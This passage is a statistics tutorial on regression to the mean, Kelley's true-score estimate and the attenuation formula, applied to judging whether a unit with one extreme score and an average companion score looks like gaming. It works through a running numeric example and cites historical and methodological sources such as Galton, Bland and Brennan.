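# Predicting companion metrics from an extreme score using correlation and reliability

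## An extreme score and its companion metrics

Regression to the mean occurs when units picked for an extreme score tend to be less extreme when measured again or on another metric. A unit is whatever receives the scores, such as a person, classroom, hospital or AI model. The tendency holds on average, and an imperfect correlation between the two sets of scores is enough to produce it. Statisticians have known of it since the 1880s, but people who read league tables and test results still mistake it for decline or cheating.

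A unit, such as a school, might score three standard deviations above average on one metric, such as mathematics, and exactly average on a related one, such as science. The metric with the extreme score is the flagged metric, and the other is the companion metric. The unit's scores on them, in standard deviations from average, are x and y respectively. Should a unit with x = +3 and y = 0 arouse suspicion?

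Pressure on a metric can raise it without raising what it stands for, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. Auditors therefore read an extreme score with ordinary companion metrics as a sign of gaming. But honest units, whose scores arise from the usual process without gaming, show the same pattern in a milder form, so auditors need a baseline for how large a gap an honest unit usually has between its extreme score and its companions.

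### Standard units and correlation

Mathematics marks and science marks may be on different scales, so comparing them requires a common one. A score in standard units is the raw score's distance from the mean of the reference population, divided by that population's standard deviation. The reference population is the set of units, such as schools, from which the analyst estimates means, spreads and correlations. If a test has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a mark of 800 becomes (800 − 500) / 100 = +3. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), about one unit in 740 scores that high or higher. Among 3,000 schools, about four would therefore be expected to do so even if nothing were wrong.

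Correlation measures how tightly two metrics cluster around a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Correlation*, in the online data science textbook Inferential Thinking, calculates it by converting both variables to standard units, multiplying each point's two values together and averaging the products. The textbook's example uses the points (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1), (4, 5), (5, 2) and (6, 7). Their products are 0.95, 0.14, 0.33, 0.24, −0.57 and 2.61, which average 0.62. The product for (5, 2) is negative because the point is above average on one variable and below average on the other. More than two-thirds of the total comes from (6, 7), so one extreme point can dominate the correlation in a small data set.

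### True score, error and reliability

Repeated measurements of the same thing vary. Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, give the example of a walk to work that takes 16 minutes one day, 15.5 the next and 16.5 the day after. The true score is the average over unlimited independent repetitions of the same measurement, and the three days suggest it is 16 minutes. Measurement error is a single observation minus the true score, so if the true score is 16, the errors are 0, −0.5 and +0.5 minutes.

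A true score, under this definition, can include a consistent error. If the walker's watch adds a minute to every journey, the long-run average includes that minute, and so does the true score. Revelle and Condon therefore warn against confusing a true score with the truth. Their warning also applies to gaming. A school that coaches its pupils on leaked questions every year has a high true score on the test, even if the pupils know little mathematics.

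The model behind these terms fits on one line:

observed score = true score + error

Lewis's version, in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, adds several assumptions. Errors have a mean of zero and the same spread at every level of true score, so the test measures a top unit as precisely as an average one. True scores and errors are both normally distributed. When a unit has scores on two metrics, the errors in those scores are unrelated. This last assumption can easily fail. For example, if a hospital's data clerk falls ill, the hospital may submit bad figures for every metric at once, which makes the errors correlated.

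Lewis concedes that normality and equal precision hold exactly only in simulated data, but argues that the model's formulas still work well in many settings. This argument is reasonable near the middle of a distribution, where most units lie, but it deserves more caution at +3, where a test may have too few hard questions to distinguish the best units.

Because errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores. If true scores have a variance of 80 and errors have a variance of 20, observed scores have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.80.

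Nobody can observe a true score, so analysts estimate reliability indirectly, often by measuring the same units twice. Bland (2004), in *Regression towards the mean*, uses the pulse rates that two observers recorded for 185 students. The two observers' readings correlated at 0.675. If the observers were equally precise and their errors unrelated, that correlation is the reliability of a single reading, so about two-thirds of the variance reflects differences between students and the rest is error. In a group whose pulses differed less, the same errors would make up a larger share of the variance and the reliability would be lower, which is why Lewis cautions against carrying a reliability from one population to another.

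In these terms the running example looks like this:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Score on the flagged metric, x | +3 standard units |
| Score on the companion metric, y | 0 standard units |
| Reliability of the flagged metric | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the companion metric | 0.70 |
| Correlation between true scores | 0.75 |
| Correlation between observed scores | 0.56 |
| Errors on the two metrics | independent |

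Measurement error in either metric lowers the observed correlation, which is 0.75 × √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.5612. In standard units, each metric has a variance of 1. The flagged metric has a reliability of 0.80, so its errors have a variance of 0.20 and a standard deviation of √0.20 ≈ 0.45. The companion has a reliability of 0.70, so its errors have a standard deviation of √0.30 ≈ 0.55.

### Galton's families

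Francis Galton came upon regression to the mean while studying heredity, using family records he collected by offering prizes. His 1886 paper, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*, compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied each woman's height by 1.08 to put it on the male scale, averaged the two parents into a "mid-parent", and expressed every height as a distance from the population average of 68¼ inches. The children were, on average, two-thirds as far from the population average as their mid-parents. For example, mid-parents three inches above it had children who averaged two inches above it.

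Galton explained regression by ancestry. He thought that a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from remoter ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, so the remoter ancestors dilute the parents' contribution. But when he grouped families by the children's height, he found that mid-parents deviated from the average only one-third as much as their children. Dilution cannot explain this, because children do not pass their height on to their parents. Galton himself gave the statistical reason, which is that people of middling height are so numerous that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of ordinary parents than the ordinary son of very unusual ones. Historians disagree about how far he took this statistical explanation. Krashniak and Lamm (2021), in *Francis Galton's regression towards mediocrity and the stability of types*, argue against the common account that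 after 1885 Galton explained regression as a statistical phenomenon and no longer as a result of inheritance.

The steps of two-thirds and one-third differ because they are measured in inches. An average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height, by a factor of √2 if the two heights are unrelated. Galton had checked that spouses' heights were roughly unrelated by counting 32 marriages between a tall and a short person and 27 between two tall or two short people. A standard unit of mid-parent height is therefore fewer inches than a standard unit of child height. In standard units, the step from parents to children is 2/3 ÷ √2 = 0.47 and the step from children to parents is 1/3 × √2 = 0.47. Both are close to the correlation of 0.46 that Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013) report for Galton's table in *Elliptical Insights*.

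Galton smoothed his figures by hand, but the slopes do not depend on that. Han, Ma and Zhu (2015), in *Galton's Family Heights Data Revisited*, note that least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, also gives slopes of about two-thirds in one direction and one-third in the other. They dispute his interpretation, however, pointing out that someone who started with the children could conclude that human height is becoming more dispersed. To find the underlying relationship between the two variables, they prefer methods that allow for error in both. They have a case for that aim, but an auditor wants to predict the companion score of a unit noticed for its flagged score, x. The right quantity for that is the average companion score among units with the same x. The prediction starts from x because that is the score that drew attention to the unit.

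Heights do not have to converge or disperse from one generation to the next. Galton observed that each generation has the same proportion of people at every height. Children of tall parents are shorter than their parents on average, but their heights vary widely, and some grow taller than their parents, so the proportion of very tall people is maintained. In Inferential Thinking's *The Regression Line*, children whose mid-parents stand at 1.5 standard units average below 1.5, though some are above it. Likewise, an honest unit can be as extreme on its companion metric as on the flagged one, or more so.

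### Two sources of regression

The rule also applies outside families. Bland and Altman (1994) write in *Some examples of regression towards the mean* that any group chosen for extreme values on one variable will lie closer to the average on another, and that the effect is larger when the correlation is weaker. So anything that holds the correlation below 1 is a source of regression. Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, name measurement error and every factor that affects different subjects to different extents. For a flagged unit, these sources are error in the flagged score and real differences between what the two metrics measure.

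Units selected for a high score tend to have upward measurement errors. A score of +3 can come from a true score of +3 and no error, or from a lower true score and an upward error. The second case is more common because far more units have lower true scores. In the running example, only about one unit in 80 has an upward error of a full standard unit on the flagged metric, but such units are overrepresented among those scoring +3. When the group is measured again, the new errors average zero, so its average score falls. Bland's pulse data, which include two readings for each student, show this effect. Students whose first reading exceeded 90 beats a minute averaged 100.2 on that reading and 90.4 on the second, while the average first reading for all students was 72.6. Kelley's formula estimates the true score behind an observed one, and therefore how much of the observed score is due to error.

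Real differences between what the two metrics measure would produce regression even if both were free of error. A school can owe its mathematics results to a gifted department head who has no part in science teaching. Schools at the very top in mathematics tend to have several advantages like this that don't help in science. Repeated testing averages out errors in the flagged score, but it cannot remove this part of the gap. In the running example, the true scores have a correlation of only 0.75.

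Error in the companion metric widens the spread of companion scores across the whole population but does not change the flagged units' average companion score. That average therefore lies fewer standard deviations from the population mean.

Galton's height data allow a rough separation of measurement error from real differences. He was often unsure whether people had kept their shoes on, and he reckoned that a recorded height was as likely as not to be wrong by more than two-thirds of an inch. Half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the average. Squaring the ratio of these two figures gives 0.15, so error made up about 15% of the variance. If children's true heights had followed their mid-parents' perfectly, errors of that size would still have reduced the correlation to about 0.85. The actual correlation was 0.46, so most of the shortfall must come from real differences between parents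 and children. Healy and Goldstein argue more generally that regression is merely a statistical artefact only if the true values are perfectly correlated, which they think is rare in practice.

Bland describes educational research on children classed as "gifted" because their IQ exceeded a cut-off. Their school attainment averaged fewer standard deviations above the mean than their IQ did, and this was taken as evidence that schools were failing them. But IQ and attainment are imperfectly correlated, so children chosen for high IQ would show some gap even in excellent schools.

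## Estimating the true level behind an extreme score

A unit that scores +3 probably has a true score somewhat below +3. Kelley's estimate corrects for this. It is a weighted average of the unit's own score and the population mean:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × population mean

In standard units the population mean is 0, so the estimate in the running example is 0.80 × 3 = +2.4. For a school that scores 800 on a test with a mean of 500, the same reliability gives 0.80 × 800 + 0.20 × 500 = 740.

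### Where the formula comes from

Kelley's estimate is the regression line that predicts true scores from observed ones. The slope of such a line is the covariance of the two variables (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of the predictor. Because errors are unrelated to true scores, the covariance of true and observed scores is just the variance of true scores. This gives

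slope = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores = reliability

The line passes through the means of both variables, which are equal because errors average zero. With a reliability of 0.80, a unit's estimated true score is therefore 80% as far from the population mean as its observed score.

The expected score on a parallel repeat is also +2.4. A parallel repeat is a second measurement with the same true score and error variance but a new, unrelated error. The new error averages zero, so the repeat equals the true score on average. For the students in Bland's pulse data whose first reading exceeded 90, the formula predicts an average second reading of 72.6 + 0.675 × (100.2 − 72.6) = 91.2, close to the actual 90.4.

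In practice, conditions often change between a first measurement and its repeat. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) compares midterm and final scores from a single course. At least five things changed between the two exams, and the course had no past scores or retest records from which to estimate reliability. Estimating it from the two exams would have meant assuming that both measured the same thing, which was the point in dispute.

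Truman Kelley, a professor of education and psychology at Stanford, developed the method for school tests. *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture* (Stigler, 1990) traces it to a book Kelley published in 1923. Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927) credited Galton with discovering regression and gave teachers a worked example. A pupil, Mary Doe, scores 90 on a reading test with a grade mean of 66 and a reliability of 0.75, so her estimated true score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84. Later writers on measurement often cite Kelley's 1947 textbook, *Fundamentals of Statistics*, for the formula.

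### Two standard errors

Two standard errors have similar names but different uses. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of observed scores around a fixed true score. In standard units, it is √(1 − reliability), or √0.20 ≈ 0.45 when reliability is 0.80. The standard error of estimation is the standard deviation of true scores among units with the same observed score. It is √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or √(0.80 × 0.20) = 0.40.

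An auditor who knows only the observed score needs an interval centred on +2.4 and based on the standard error of estimation. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, about 95% of honest units scoring +3 have true scores between +1.6 and +3.2, and about one in 15 has a true score of +3 or more. Repeat scores vary more widely than true scores because each contains a fresh error. Their standard deviation is √(0.16 + 0.20) = 0.60, so about one in six of these units will reach +3 again.

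A common mistake is to centre the standard error of measurement on the observed score. For units scoring +3, this gives a supposed 95% range of +2.1 to +3.9, which contains the true scores of only about three-quarters of them. Kelley expected most testers to keep using raw scores, and thought the correction hardly worth the labour when reliability was high. Over the whole population, the correction reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.40. It matters most for the extreme units that auditors are likely to examine. Among units scoring +3, the raw score is too high by 0.6 on average, so its typical error is √(0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.72.

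### Groups above a cut-off

Auditors may examine every unit above a cut-off rather than units at one exact score. Kelley's formula is linear, so it also works for averages, and the analyst multiplies the group's average distance from the population mean by the reliability. Under a normal distribution, units above +3 average +3.28, so their true scores average 0.80 × 3.28 = +2.63. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, derive a general formula for the average true value of a selected group under normality, which gives the same figure.

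Errors also affect which units enter the group. If an auditor could rank units by their true scores and take the same number from the top, their true scores would average +2.94. Lu and Smits prove that, for any distribution of true values and errors, scaling up the errors can never raise the group's average true value when the share of units selected is fixed.

The correction is necessary because the scores determined who entered the group. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, notes a standard assumption that errors average zero in any group whose members were not selected by their observed scores. If an inspector visited a hundred schools in alphabetical order, the upward and downward errors in the schools' scores would largely cancel, and the average score would need almost no correction.

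### The Bayesian version

Bayes' rule leads to the same estimate. It combines how common each true score is with how often that true score would produce the observed one. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, true scores near +2.4 in the running example are about 7.6 times as common as true scores near +3. A unit at +2.4 needs an error of about +0.6 to score +3, which is 0.41 times as common as the near-zero error that a unit at +3 needs. The product of these ratios is about 3.1, so a unit that scores +3 is about three times as likely to have a true score near +2.4 as near +3.

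Repeating this calculation for every possible true score gives the posterior distribution, which describes what the analyst should believe about the true score after seeing the observed one. Its mean is a weighted average of the observed score and the population mean. The observed score's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the error variance (1/0.20 = 5), and the population mean's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the true-score variance (1/0.80 = 1.25). The observed score therefore gets 5/6.25 = 80% of the weight, and the posterior mean is +2.4. The posterior variance is 1/6.25 = 0.16, and its square root, 0.40, is the standard error of estimation.

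Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, applies this rule to educational experiments run at many sites and proves that the weight on each site's result is its reliability, so less precise results get less weight. In the running example, a school with a quarter as many pupils might have four times the error variance, 0.80 instead of 0.20. Its weight would be 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.50, and a score of +3 would give an estimate of +1.5. A larger school with a score of +2.5 would rank above it, with an estimate of +2.0. An analyst who applies the same reliability to large and small units will therefore overestimate small units with very high scores.

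Lee also warns that the Bayesian rule does not follow from reliability alone when the distributions are not normal. Kelley's estimate still has the smallest average squared error of any straight-line prediction, but the best prediction may be a curve, for example when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

### Stein's paradox

Kelley treated the population mean and the reliability as known. In practice, analysts often estimate them from the same scores they want to correct, an approach called empirical Bayes. A theorem from the 1950s and 1960s shows that correction can help even with these estimates.

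Suppose an analyst has one measurement of each of several unknown quantities, with independent normal errors of equal and known variance. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Charles Stein, later working with Willard James, proved that for three or more quantities, shrinking all the measurements toward a common point gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Statisticians found this paradoxical because the quantities need not be related. Stigler, for example, asks how prices in Florida could improve an estimate of the price of French wine.

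Stigler's answer uses Galton's discovery that two variables have two regression lines. For units with a given true score, observed scores average that true score. Taking a raw score at face value therefore amounts to using the line that predicts observed scores from true ones, when the analyst needs the line that predicts true scores from observed ones. Nobody can plot that second line, because the true values are unknown, but its slope can be estimated from the spread of the observed scores. In the early 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris studied a version that shrinks every score toward the average of all the scores. Apart from a small adjustment for the number of units, its slope is

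1 − (error variance / variance of observed scores)

which is an estimate of the reliability. If 3,000 schools have an observed variance of 100 and the error variance is 20, the slope is 0.80, as in Kelley's formula. Stigler adds that Kelley proved nothing like Stein's theorem.

The theorem applies only to the total error over all units, so the estimate for an individual unit can get worse, for example when its true score is exceptional.

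### Bias against exceptional units

If a school's true score is +3, its observed scores average +3 over many repeated measurements, but its Kelley estimates average +2.4. The Kelley estimate is biased toward the population mean for any fixed true score that differs from that mean.

Brennan regards this bias as part of a substantial tradeoff for the smaller standard error, and shows that Kelley's estimates also conflict with classical test theory. The theory assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores, but Kelley's estimates tend to be too low for units with high true scores and too high for units with low ones. As a result, definitions of reliability that are equivalent for raw scores give different values for Kelley's estimates. In the running example, the estimates have a variance of 0.80² = 0.64 and the true scores have a variance of 0.80. Dividing true variance by score variance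 gives 1.25, which is impossible for a reliability because it exceeds 1. Subtracting the ratio of error variance to score variance from 1 gives 1 − 0.20/0.64 = 0.69. The squared correlation with true scores is still 0.80. Brennan concludes that the estimates have a consistent logic of their own but are not an integral part of classical test theory.

One reply draws on the distinction between measurement and prediction in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares, 2024). Measurement describes the observed scores that a given true score produces, while prediction estimates the true score from observed data. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average true score among units with the same data. An auditor faces the prediction problem. The bias against a school with a true score of +3 is real, but the auditor cannot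 tell that school apart from others with an observed score of +3, and taking all their scores at face value would overstate their true scores by an average of 0.6. More data would reduce the bias. If the school averaged +3 over four parallel tests, the error variance of that average would be 0.05, its reliability would be 0.80/0.85 = 0.94, and the estimate would rise to +2.82.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to count exceptional units. Kelley's estimates vary less than true scores do, so too few of them are extreme. Among 3,000 schools with normally distributed scores, we would expect about 1.2 to have true scores above +3, but only about 0.3 to have Kelley estimates that high.

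Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*, found a related problem when estimating how often two versions of a test would agree on who passes. In one simulation, with 20 questions, a reliability of 0.714 and a pass mark of 9, the correct agreement rate was 77.5%. Raw scores gave 80.2% and Kelley's estimates gave 74.9%. Using the square root of the reliability as the slope, which restores the spread of the true scores, gave 77.6%. In the running example, that slope would be √0.80 ≈ 0.89, which suits counting exceptional schools, but 0.80 is still better for predicting one school's repeat score.

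### The choice of group mean

Kelley's estimate also depends on which group's mean the analyst uses. Suppose two groups of schools have means of 0 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.80. A school that scores +3 has an estimated true score of +2.4 if it belongs to the higher group, but 0.80 × 3 + 0.20 × (−1) = +2.2 if it belongs to the lower group. A school in the lower group would have to score +3.25 to receive an estimate of +2.4. *Two Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences* (Wainer and Brown, 2004) examines medical school admission and licensing scores by race. A longer version of the article adds this effect as a third paradox, called Kelley's paradox.

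If the difference between the groups is real, using separate means protects honest schools in the lower group, even though it seems unfair to mark a school down because similar schools did badly. Honest schools in the lower group that score +3 will average +2.2 on a repeat. An auditor who expected +2.4 from every school would find them 0.2 short on average, and might mistake the shortfall for a sign of gaming.

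Using separate group means still puts exceptional schools in the lower group at a disadvantage. Schools with a true score of +3 receive estimates that average +2.4 in the higher group and +2.2 in the lower group. Their raw scores have the same average in both groups, but a given raw score implies a lower average true score in the lower group.

College admissions raise a similar conflict. Ideally, a given admission score would imply the same chance of graduating in every group. Future graduates would also have the same average score in every group, and so would future non-graduates. *The SAT as a proxy debate over reparations* (2026) describes a 2016 theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues that no scoring system can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal graduation rates or the scores predict perfectly.

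The right choice therefore depends on the purpose. A prize for performance should depend on the performance alone, which favours one rule for everyone. A prediction of a repeat score should use group means when they improve accuracy. The two estimates differ by (1 − reliability) times the difference in group means, so a more reliable test reduces the conflict. At a reliability of 0.95, the gap in the example would be only 0.05.

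Brennan points out that a person has, in theory, one Kelley estimate for each subgroup they belong to. A school may be small, rural and selective, and each of these groups has a different mean. An analyst can combine these characteristics in one prediction, and can add companion scores, as long as there are enough similar units to estimate their effects. The analyst should choose the characteristics and scores before looking at the flagged unit, since otherwise it would be easy to pick the group that makes the unit look most suspicious.

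## Predicting a companion metric for an honest unit

Kelley's estimate gives the score to expect when a unit repeats the same metric. An auditor who compares two metrics needs the score to expect on the other one. For an honest unit, with both metrics in standard units, it is

expected companion score = observed correlation × x

In the running example, this is 0.5612 × 3 = +1.68, so a school that is exceptional in mathematics should be good, but not exceptional, at science.

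Statisticians call this average over honest units with the same x a conditional expectation. Individual schools are scattered widely around it.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose the analyst predicts y by multiplying x by some number b. The prediction misses by y − bx, and the average squared miss over the reference population is

average of y² − 2b × average of xy + b² × average of x²

In standard units, the averages of x² and y² are both 1, and the average of xy is the correlation, r. The expression becomes

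1 − 2br + b² = (b − r)² + (1 − r²)

Only the first term on the right depends on b, and it is zero when b equals r. The correlation r is therefore the best multiplier and gives an average squared miss of 1 − r².

The same algebra gives the error from expecting the two scores to match, which means setting b to 1. In the running example, the average squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.5612) = 0.88, so the typical error is 0.94. An auditor who ignored x and predicted an average companion score for every unit would have a typical error of 1, while one who used the best multiplier would have a typical error of 0.83. Expecting a match is barely better than ignoring the flagged metric, and it is worse when the correlation is below 0.5.

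The line derived so far is only the best straight-line prediction. The average companion score at each value of x lies exactly on that line if the two metrics are jointly normal, which means that each metric and every weighted sum of the two is normally distributed. Companion scores then also have the same spread around the line at every x.

### The range of honest scores

A unit's residual is its observed companion score minus its predicted one. Among honest units, residuals have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which in the running example is √(1 − 0.315) = 0.83. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so 95% of honest units with x = +3 have companion scores between

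1.68 − 1.96 × 0.83 = 0.06 and 1.68 + 1.96 × 0.83 = 3.31

The example's companion score of 0 is just below this range. This is unusual for an honest unit but not extraordinary, since the range is defined so that one honest unit in 40 falls below it. About one in 18 honest units that score +3 on the flagged metric scores above +3 on the companion.

This narrow miss depends heavily on the correlation. At x = +3, the range excludes 0 only if the observed correlation is above about 0.547. If the correlation were 0.54 instead of 0.56, the range would include 0.

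The range is wide because a moderate correlation removes little of the uncertainty about a single unit. A correlation of 0.56 reduces the standard deviation of companion scores by 17%, from 1 to 0.83. Halving it would take a correlation of 0.87.

### The raw-score version

Auditors usually receive raw marks, and can use them directly. Ionescu, in *Unit 5*, a set of lecture slides on regression, gives the line in both forms. In raw scores it is

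predicted Y = mean of Y + r × (SD of Y / SD of X) × (X − mean of X)

where SD stands for standard deviation and X and Y are the raw scores on the flagged and companion metrics.

Suppose the mathematics test has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and the science test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each extra mathematics point raises the predicted science mark by 0.5612 × 10/100 = 0.056. A school that scores 800 in mathematics is 300 points above the mean, so its predicted science mark is 50 + 0.056 × 300 = 66.8. The residual standard deviation is 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 marks, which gives a 95% range of 50.6 to 83.1. The average science mark of 50 is less than one mark below this range.

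### From one observed score to the other

The observed correlation combines the two sources of regression, measurement error and real differences between the metrics. To separate them, write each observed score as a true score plus an error and multiply the two scores together. The product has four parts:

- true x × true y
- true x × error in y
- error in x × true y
- error in x × error in y

Errors are unrelated to true scores and to each other, so the last three parts average zero, and the covariance of the observed scores equals the covariance of the true scores. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) use this fact in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* to work out how the parts of a test are related.

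In standard units, the covariance of the observed scores is their correlation. The covariance of the true scores is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the reliabilities. Setting the two equal gives the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

This formula gives the example's observed correlation of 0.5612. Analysts can also invert it to estimate the true correlation from the observed one.

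The formula splits the prediction into steps. Each row of this table multiplies the previous row's result by one factor and gives the product in standard deviations of the quantity in the first column.

| Quantity | Multiply by | Expected value | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed flagged score | – | 3.00 | – |
| True flagged score | √0.80 = 0.894 | 2.68 | 0.32 |
| True companion score | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.67 |
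| Observed companion score | √0.70 = 0.837 | 1.68 | 0.33 |

The second row is Kelley's estimate in different units. Kelley's formula gives +2.4 standard deviations of observed scores. True scores vary less, with a standard deviation 0.894 times as large, so the same estimate is 2.4 / 0.894 = 2.68 standard deviations of true scores.

In the third row, the two metrics differ for real reasons, such as the gifted mathematics head who does not teach science. In the last row, the school's expected mark does not change. It equals fewer standard deviations only because error spreads out all schools' marks.

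An auditor may want to predict the true companion score instead of the observed one. Holland and Hoskens (2002), in *Classical Test Theory as a First-Order Item Response Theory*, derive general results for predicting a true score on one test from an observed score on another. In the running example, the expected value is again +1.68, measured in standard deviations of observed companion scores. The standard deviation around that value is 0.62 instead of 0.83, because the true score does not include the companion's measurement error.

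The amounts lost in the table depend on the order of the steps, so they don't reliably show which source matters more. Removing one source at a time gives a fairer comparison. If both metrics were free of error, the prediction would be 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If the true scores were perfectly correlated but the errors remained, it would be 0.748 × 3 = 2.24. In this example, measurement error and real differences matter almost equally.

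The residual variance of 0.685, which determines the width of the range, has three parts. The companion's own error contributes 0.300. Real differences contribute 0.306, which is the companion's true variance of 0.70 multiplied by the share that the flagged metric's true score leaves unexplained, 1 − 0.75². Error in the flagged score pulls the prediction down but contributes only 0.079 to the variance around it.

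The effect of retesting therefore depends on which metric is retested. If the auditor averaged four parallel measurements of the companion, the prediction would stay at +1.68 on the original scale, but the range would narrow to between 0.35 and 3.01. If the school instead averaged +3 over four parallel tests of the flagged metric, the prediction would rise to +1.98, because less of the flagged score would be luck.

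### Predictions for other metrics

This table gives the expected companion score for an honest unit with x = +3, with the 95% range in brackets, assuming joint normality and independent errors.

| True correlation | Both reliabilities 0.95 | Reliabilities 0.80 and 0.70 | Both reliabilities 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.43 (−0.30 to 3.15) | 1.12 (−0.70 to 2.94) | 0.90 (−0.97 to 2.77) |
| 0.75 | 2.14 (0.76 to 3.51) | 1.68 (0.06 to 3.31) | 1.35 (−0.40 to 3.10) |
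| 0.90 | 2.57 (1.55 to 3.58) | 2.02 (0.57 to 3.47) | 1.62 (−0.03 to 3.27) |
| 1.00 | 2.85 (2.24 to 3.46) | 2.24 (0.94 to 3.55) | 1.80 (0.23 to 3.37) |

Whether an average companion score falls within the honest range depends on the true correlation and the reliability of both tests. If two excellent tests measure nearly the same skill, an average score is far outside the range. If the true correlation is 0.50, it is inside the range even when both tests are excellent, because many honest units are good at one thing and ordinary at the other. The range also includes 0, the average score, when both reliabilities are below about 0.55, even if the true scores are perfectly correlated.

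An auditor should therefore look for companion metrics that have high reliability and a high true correlation with the flagged metric. An average score on any one weakly related or noisy companion provides little information, so a long list of them may be less thorough than it looks.

### Why the top unit seldom leads on both metrics

It is normal for a school that ranks first in mathematics to rank much lower in science, though the gap can look suspicious in a league table. Gregory Lewis (2014) explains why in *Why the tails come apart*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Height is an advantage in basketball, but thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player do not play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are not the best players of their time.

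One possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait does harm, for instance if extreme height makes a player less agile. Gregory Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but doubts that one exists for every pair of metrics that behaves this way. A scatter plot of two correlated metrics usually forms an ellipse. Because its ends are rounded, the point farthest to the right is not the highest, even if nothing unusual happens at the extremes.

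The post also explains this more intuitively by counting people. Suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated. If 10 people have an intelligence of +4, around 500 have one of +3. To reach a total of 5, a person at +4 needs a conscientiousness of at least +1, which about one person in six has. A person at +3 needs at least +2, which only about one in 44 has. About 11 of the 500 people at +3 therefore have totals of 5 or more, compared with one or two of the 10 at +4. The richest person is likely to come from the larger group, even though people at +4 are richer on average.

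The chance that the same unit leads on both metrics depends on how many units there are. At the running example's correlation of 0.56, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 69%, for two units with jointly normal metrics, and roughly 4% among 3,000 schools. For any correlation below 1, the chance falls toward zero as the number of schools grows. In the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, a reader reported simulations in which the same unit led on both metrics more than half the time only when the correlation exceeded about 0.95.

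The top school in mathematics out of 3,000 would typically score around +3.5. Its expected science score is 0.5612 × 3.5 = +1.96, which would rank about 75th in science. Based on mathematics scores alone, it is still the school most likely to come first in science, but it usually would not.

The post wrongly gives a unit at +4 on one metric an expected score of +2 on another when R-squared, the square of the correlation, is 0.5. An R-squared of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, so the expected score is +2.83. It would be +2 if the correlation were 0.5, which makes R-squared 0.25. Anyone who confuses R-squared with the correlation when making predictions will expect honest units to regress much further than they do.

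### Two ways to shrink by the wrong amount

Analysts who know about measurement error can still correct for it wrongly, for example by multiplying an observed score by the true correlation. For a score of +3, this gives 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, which is too high by 0.57. The true correlation relates true scores to each other, but the observed +3 includes some luck, and the companion score will contain its own errors. The mistake is tempting because researchers often publish the corrected correlation, which seems more scientific than the observed one.

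The other mistake is to shrink x to +2.4 with Kelley's formula and then multiply by the observed correlation. This gives 0.5612 × 2.4 = 1.35, which is too low by 0.34. Error in the flagged metric has already reduced the observed correlation, so this corrects for it twice.

| Calculation | Predicted companion score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation × observed score | 1.68 | 0.06 to 3.31 |
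| True correlation × observed score | 2.25 | 0.95 to 3.55 |
| Observed correlation × Kelley's estimate | 1.35 | −0.28 to 2.97 |

These mistakes give an auditor misleading ranges. The range in the second row is centred too high, and its residual standard deviation of √(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66 is too small. About 19% of honest units with x = +3 would fall below the range's lower limit, when the auditor expects 2.5%. The third row uses the correct residual standard deviation of 0.83, but the example's companion score of 0 falls well inside its range, so an auditor using it would miss some units that deserve a closer look.

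The prediction can also start from Kelley's estimate, 2.4, with a multiplier that converts a true flagged score into an expected companion score. That multiplier is the observed correlation divided by the flagged metric's reliability, 0.5612 / 0.80 = 0.70. Multiplying 2.4 by the unrounded figure, 0.7016, gives 1.68 again. It is simpler to multiply the observed score by the observed correlation.

This assumes that the flagged unit took the same kind of test as the reference population. If the reference schools took a short test and the flagged school took a longer, more reliable one, the correlation observed with the short test would be too low for the flagged school. The analyst would then need to recalculate the correlation from the true correlation and the reliabilities that apply to that school.

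### What the companion adds to the estimate of the flagged metric

The companion score also helps estimate the unit's true flagged score. Without it, the best estimate was +2.40. A companion score of 0 is lower than expected for an honest unit at +3, so it lowers the estimate, but only to +2.12.

Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, extend Kelley's formula to cases like this one by replacing the population mean with the score that the unit's companion metrics predict for it. Their best linear prediction is a weighted average of that predicted score and the unit's own score. The weights depend on the reliability of the unit's own score and on how closely the companион metrics are related to the true score.

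With a single companion, the weight on the unit's own score is

(reliability of x − r²) / (1 − r²) = (0.80 − 0.315) / (1 − 0.315) = 0.708

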